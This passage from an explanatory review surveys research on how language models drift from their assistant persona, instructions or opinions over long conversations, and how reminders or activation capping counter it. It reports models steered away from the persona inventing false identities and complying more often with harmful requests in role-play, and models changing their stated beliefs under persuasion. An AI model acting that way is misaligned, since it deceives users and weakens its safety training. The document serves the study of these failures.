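A third candidate explanation is a return to the behaviour that post-training made most probable. The log-odds formula represents this tendency as the prior, which stays the same as the conversation grows. The prior can explain which behaviour a model drifts towards, but something else has to weaken the instructions' influence first.

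Li's team also designed a version of attention that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share. Success with this remedy wouldn't show what causes drift, because extra attention to the instructions would counteract drift even if it came from evidence in the conversation.

### Therapy, philosophy and code

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside the model. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and averaged each model's internal vectors for each character. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average vector when the model answers as itself minus the average over the characters. A high value along this axis means the model is close to its usual persona.

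When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant end of this axis, the models more often claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering them towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a villain.

The researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their usual persona when the subject was coding or writing. They moved far from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models tested and for each of the three models that played the user.

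Of three possible causes of the drift, only the content of the conversation fits. The models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't be the cause. Nor can a return to trained behavior, because the models were moving away from the persona that post-training had given them. A user who describes their hands shaking in a pottery class is writing something a friend or therapist would usually answer, and a model that infers this might answer as one.

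However, the evidence doesn't seem to have accumulated as simply as the log-odds formula describes. In that formula, each message adds to a running total, so its content should predict the change in the model's position better than the position itself. But Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position along the axis, and only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. The models apparently responded mostly to the latest message.

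This comparison isn't conclusive, because the earlier turns of a conversation shape what the user writes later. A user who demands to know what it feels like when the tokens run out has usually spent several turns leading up to the question. Giving a model the same final message after different histories would separate the effect of the history from that of the message.

The researchers also tested whether distance from the assistant persona matters for safety. They opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model tended to comply more often when its first reply was further from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as the model complied more often when playing a demon than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

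To keep a model near its usual persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ along the axis:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h^{\top}v-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector and $v$ is the axis. If the minimum is 5, the method raises a value of 3 along the axis to 5 and leaves a value of 7 unchanged. Applying this in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four standard tests. Post-training had evidently made the assistant persona the default without making other personas hard to bring out.

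### Twenty-three models in a long coding session

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations had at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent, some with more than 2,000 user turns. They copied the context at various points, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked it an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the usual assistant manner. A typical assistant answers that it has no preferences, but after a coding session a model might just answer "Python".

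The control was filler text with the same length and division into turns. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so it excludes any effect of length alone. For their main comparison, the researchers gave 23 models the text of one session with 9,643 agent steps and measured drift at up to 12 points in the session. Drift was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted at all. Newer models vary as widely. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

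A Claude model had written the agent's side of this session, so the test shows how other companies' models respond to another model's history, not whether they would drift in a session of their own.

The size of the average effect is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge, but other judges disagreed about whether there was any drift, and the combined score of two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The judges did agree about which models drifted most. The models changed in tone and in their willingness to state preferences, but they continued to identify themselves as AI.

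Drift was present at the first measurement in each session and declined slightly afterwards. This may be partly because the researchers usually showed the model a fixed amount of text, about 30,000 characters, so the context didn't grow as the session went on. But the pattern was the same when they showed it the full text. Shuffled text from the real session and text from unrelated sessions had about as much effect as the session itself, while meaningless text did not.

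Fading attention can't explain this, because the filler was just as long. Evidence accumulation can explain it if a short stretch of coding work is enough to establish what kind of text the model is reading, and further work adds little. Drift did begin almost immediately in some models, but in others it began only after tens of steps.

If so, it is less surprising that drift barely changed when coding agents compacted their context, which means replacing older text with a summary when the context fills up. A summary of a coding session is still recognisably from a coding session. Choi and colleagues had found that a summary reduced the habits a model took over from another model's history, but over 169 compactions in Ding and colleagues' sessions, drift changed by only −0.03 points on average.

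A single reminder of about 78 tokens raised nearly all the models' scores almost to the maximum. However, it told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, which comes close to dictating the highest-scoring answers. On four tests of following a strict output format, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but so did a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona. Any fresh instruction may therefore have much the same effect. That would show that recent context can outweigh older context, but not why the model drifted.

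### Opinions after debating and reading

A model's stated opinions can change as well as its tone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again. In one set of tests, two models discussed moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, either in a debate or with one model trying to persuade the other over ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or researched the subject online, and then answered 51 survey questions. The table shows how often the answer changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on factual information.

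| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The large changes came from deliberate argument rather than unintended drift. They also may not have been departures from safety training. Claude often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this tendency made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful.

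Reading is closer to accidental drift. These percentages count changes in either direction, including any that would have happened if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. The net movement was smaller. GPT-5's answers moved 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive ones after progressive texts. All the models moved towards the politics of what they had read, which both evidence accumulation and ordinary persuasion would predict.

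Under persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, but the actions they chose, such as which of several tools to use, kept changing as the discussion went on. Longer conservative texts usually had more effect, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

Geng and colleagues also blacked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question. This didn't consistently reduce the changes, which suggests that a text's general outlook matters more than its specific arguments. However, the test covered only ten questions and three texts of each political leaning, so one changed answer moved the result by more than three percentage points.

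### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence that a model imitates its own history comes from a task that involves no persona or opinion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

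To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward did not lower the score. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

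Sinha and colleagues also measured the effect of length alone by making the whole history correct. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning both come from predicting the most likely continuation, which larger models do better. This agrees with the reversed-label experiments, in which larger models followed the demonstrations more readily.

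A Bayesian model would also make more errors after a history full of them. Suppose it considers two kinds of author equally likely, a careful one who errs 1% of the time and a careless one who errs 21% of the time. It starts with an 11% chance of error. If its first answer is wrong, the careless author becomes much more probable and the chance of another error rises to 20%. If its first answer is right, the chance falls to 9.9%. The average is

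$$0.11\times 20.1\%+0.89\times 9.9\%\approx 11\%$$

Some runs therefore get worse and others improve, but the average error rate stays at 11%, as the martingale property requires. The Bayesian account predicts that accuracy will depend on the history, but it doesn't predict the average decline that Sinha and colleagues observed when models generated their own history. Something else must start that decline. In the smaller models it could be length, because once length causes a few extra mistakes, each one makes the next more likely.

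Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't achieve this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing old reasoning from the context may have made each turn more independent. Ordinary models did better when the researchers deleted earlier turns, which gives some support to the second explanation.

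Copying an old value is a simpler form of dependence on history. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number hundreds of records one by one, without reasoning. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When he changed one number in its history to be ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before every step corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs. The model was still correctly adding one to the last number in its history, so it hadn't become more error-prone.

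### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift didn't keep growing as conversations went on. It should have if evidence or distance from the system prompt kept building up. In one of their tests, Llama and Qwen models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while new instructions increasingly pushed them towards a conversational style. In other tests, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal.

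The divergence fluctuated around a steady level. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, with a restoring force that pulls the model back whenever it strays too far. To test this, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Without reminders, the fitted values of $b$ were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But $b$ can be negative without any force pulling the values back. If the divergence at each turn is just a constant plus random noise, a high value will usually be followed by a lower one by chance, and $b$ will be −1. The fitted line will also explain about half of the variation, and in two of the three cases it explained 49%.

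The results therefore show little sign that divergence accumulates over a few turns, but they don't show that anything counteracts it. A steady gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 could reflect their different training. Of the three explanations, training fits best, though eight turns are too few to rule out slow growth. Reminders of the goal reduced the average divergence in the customer conversations by only 6% to 12%. In the rewriting test, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7.

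### Where conversations between models end up

When two models talk to each other, there is no human to bring them back to the subject. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and style. Conversations between copies started out alike, then moved towards regions of the vector space that differed from model to model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and so did discussions in which neither side had a position to defend.

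The measure that Ko and Geiping use to show that the regions are separate can't do so. For a model $A$ and its nearest neighbour $B$, it is the average squared distance between their final replies, divided by $A$'s own spread $W_A$. They take any value above one as a sign of separation. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two regions, the measure equals

$$1+\frac{W_B+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A}$$

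which can't be less than one even if the regions coincide. With equal spreads, complete overlap would give a score of 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence, although some of the regions probably overlap.

In debates between different models, each usually ended up closer to its partner's region. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way and Claude Haiku 27%. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation subtracts the same starting point from both vectors it compares, and random variation in that point then looks like movement towards the partner. Deutch and colleagues had found a similar flaw in Dai and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning. But the models' writing also showed the influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more often with it than with copies of themselves.

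Training best explains the separate regions, because the starting text was the same and only the model differed. Evidence from the context explains the partner's influence. Fading attention is a weak explanation for the regions, since they also appeared when the models had no assigned side to forget.

Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's report that, in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, philosophical discussion turned into mutual gratitude and then into exchanges of symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy returns the other's warmth slightly intensified. Such amplification would violate the martingale property, and so be an error in updating, unless the model had learned to expect such conversations to end this way.

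### Assigned personas that fade

Evidence accumulation explains models' behavior least well when the persona comes from a system prompt. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms in each stretch of four messages on an 18-item clinical scale with a maximum score of 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the start to 7.6 after 28 messages.

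The student's early replies fit the persona, so as demonstrations they should have strengthened it, but the models became less like the student they were playing. The best explanation is that the instructions lost influence as attention to them faded, and training pulled the models back to the organised, attentive manner of an assistant.

Repeating the full persona description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Each intervention stayed in the context only for the next reply. Scores mostly held steady across stretches with an intervention and fell by about five points across stretches without one, as we would expect if instructions lose influence once they are no longer recent.

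A more elaborate method slowed the decline by 87%. A separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote specific instructions about which symptoms the student should show more or less. That model was given the same 18 items as the judges, so its instructions were in effect tailored to the test. But the method's success shows that the conversation still offered chances to express the symptoms, which makes it less likely that scores fell only because the student had nothing left to tell.

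The experiment can't separate fading attention from the other possible causes of the decline. A follow-up could replace the student's earlier replies with equally long ones that show strong symptoms. If the symptoms still faded at the same rate, fading attention would be the more likely cause. If they returned, the model would be treating its earlier replies as evidence.

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

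Irrelevant text can also change how a model behaves. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science problems, presented either alone or with a long passage of Shakespeare, an earlier unrelated problem in the same conversation, or a second problem in the same message. The models reasoned less in nearly every case when the context included the extra material. With Shakespeare before the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B used 16,415 tokens on average instead of 28,771, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest drop in reasoning was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that came after another question, although its accuracy hardly changed.

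Most of the lost reasoning was checking that came after the model had a candidate answer. In Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare passage shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. To rule out differences in the earlier reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly complete reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write that part again. It stopped within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the context, 26% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text, and 46% with 16,000.

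Evidence accumulation doesn't obviously explain why a play in the context would shorten a model's mathematical reasoning, since a play contains no examples of brief mathematical reasoning. Fading attention would explain why more text has more effect. But a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on easier problems by 18%. That reasoning was normally about 8,000 tokens long, so the extra text can't have diluted attention very much.

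Training is the more likely explanation. Models may have learned to reason at length mainly on problems presented alone, and to answer more briefly when a prompt looks different. In the Olmo 3 family, the passage shortened the output by 20% to 29% in all three versions trained to reason, but lengthened it by 26% in the version without that training. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly by varying the prompts used in training.

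The shorter reasoning could worsen the other kinds of drift. Reasoning kept Qwen3 from imitating its earlier mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' task, where each step was a simple addition. On harder problems, a long context may contain more mistakes to imitate and also reduce the checking that would catch them.
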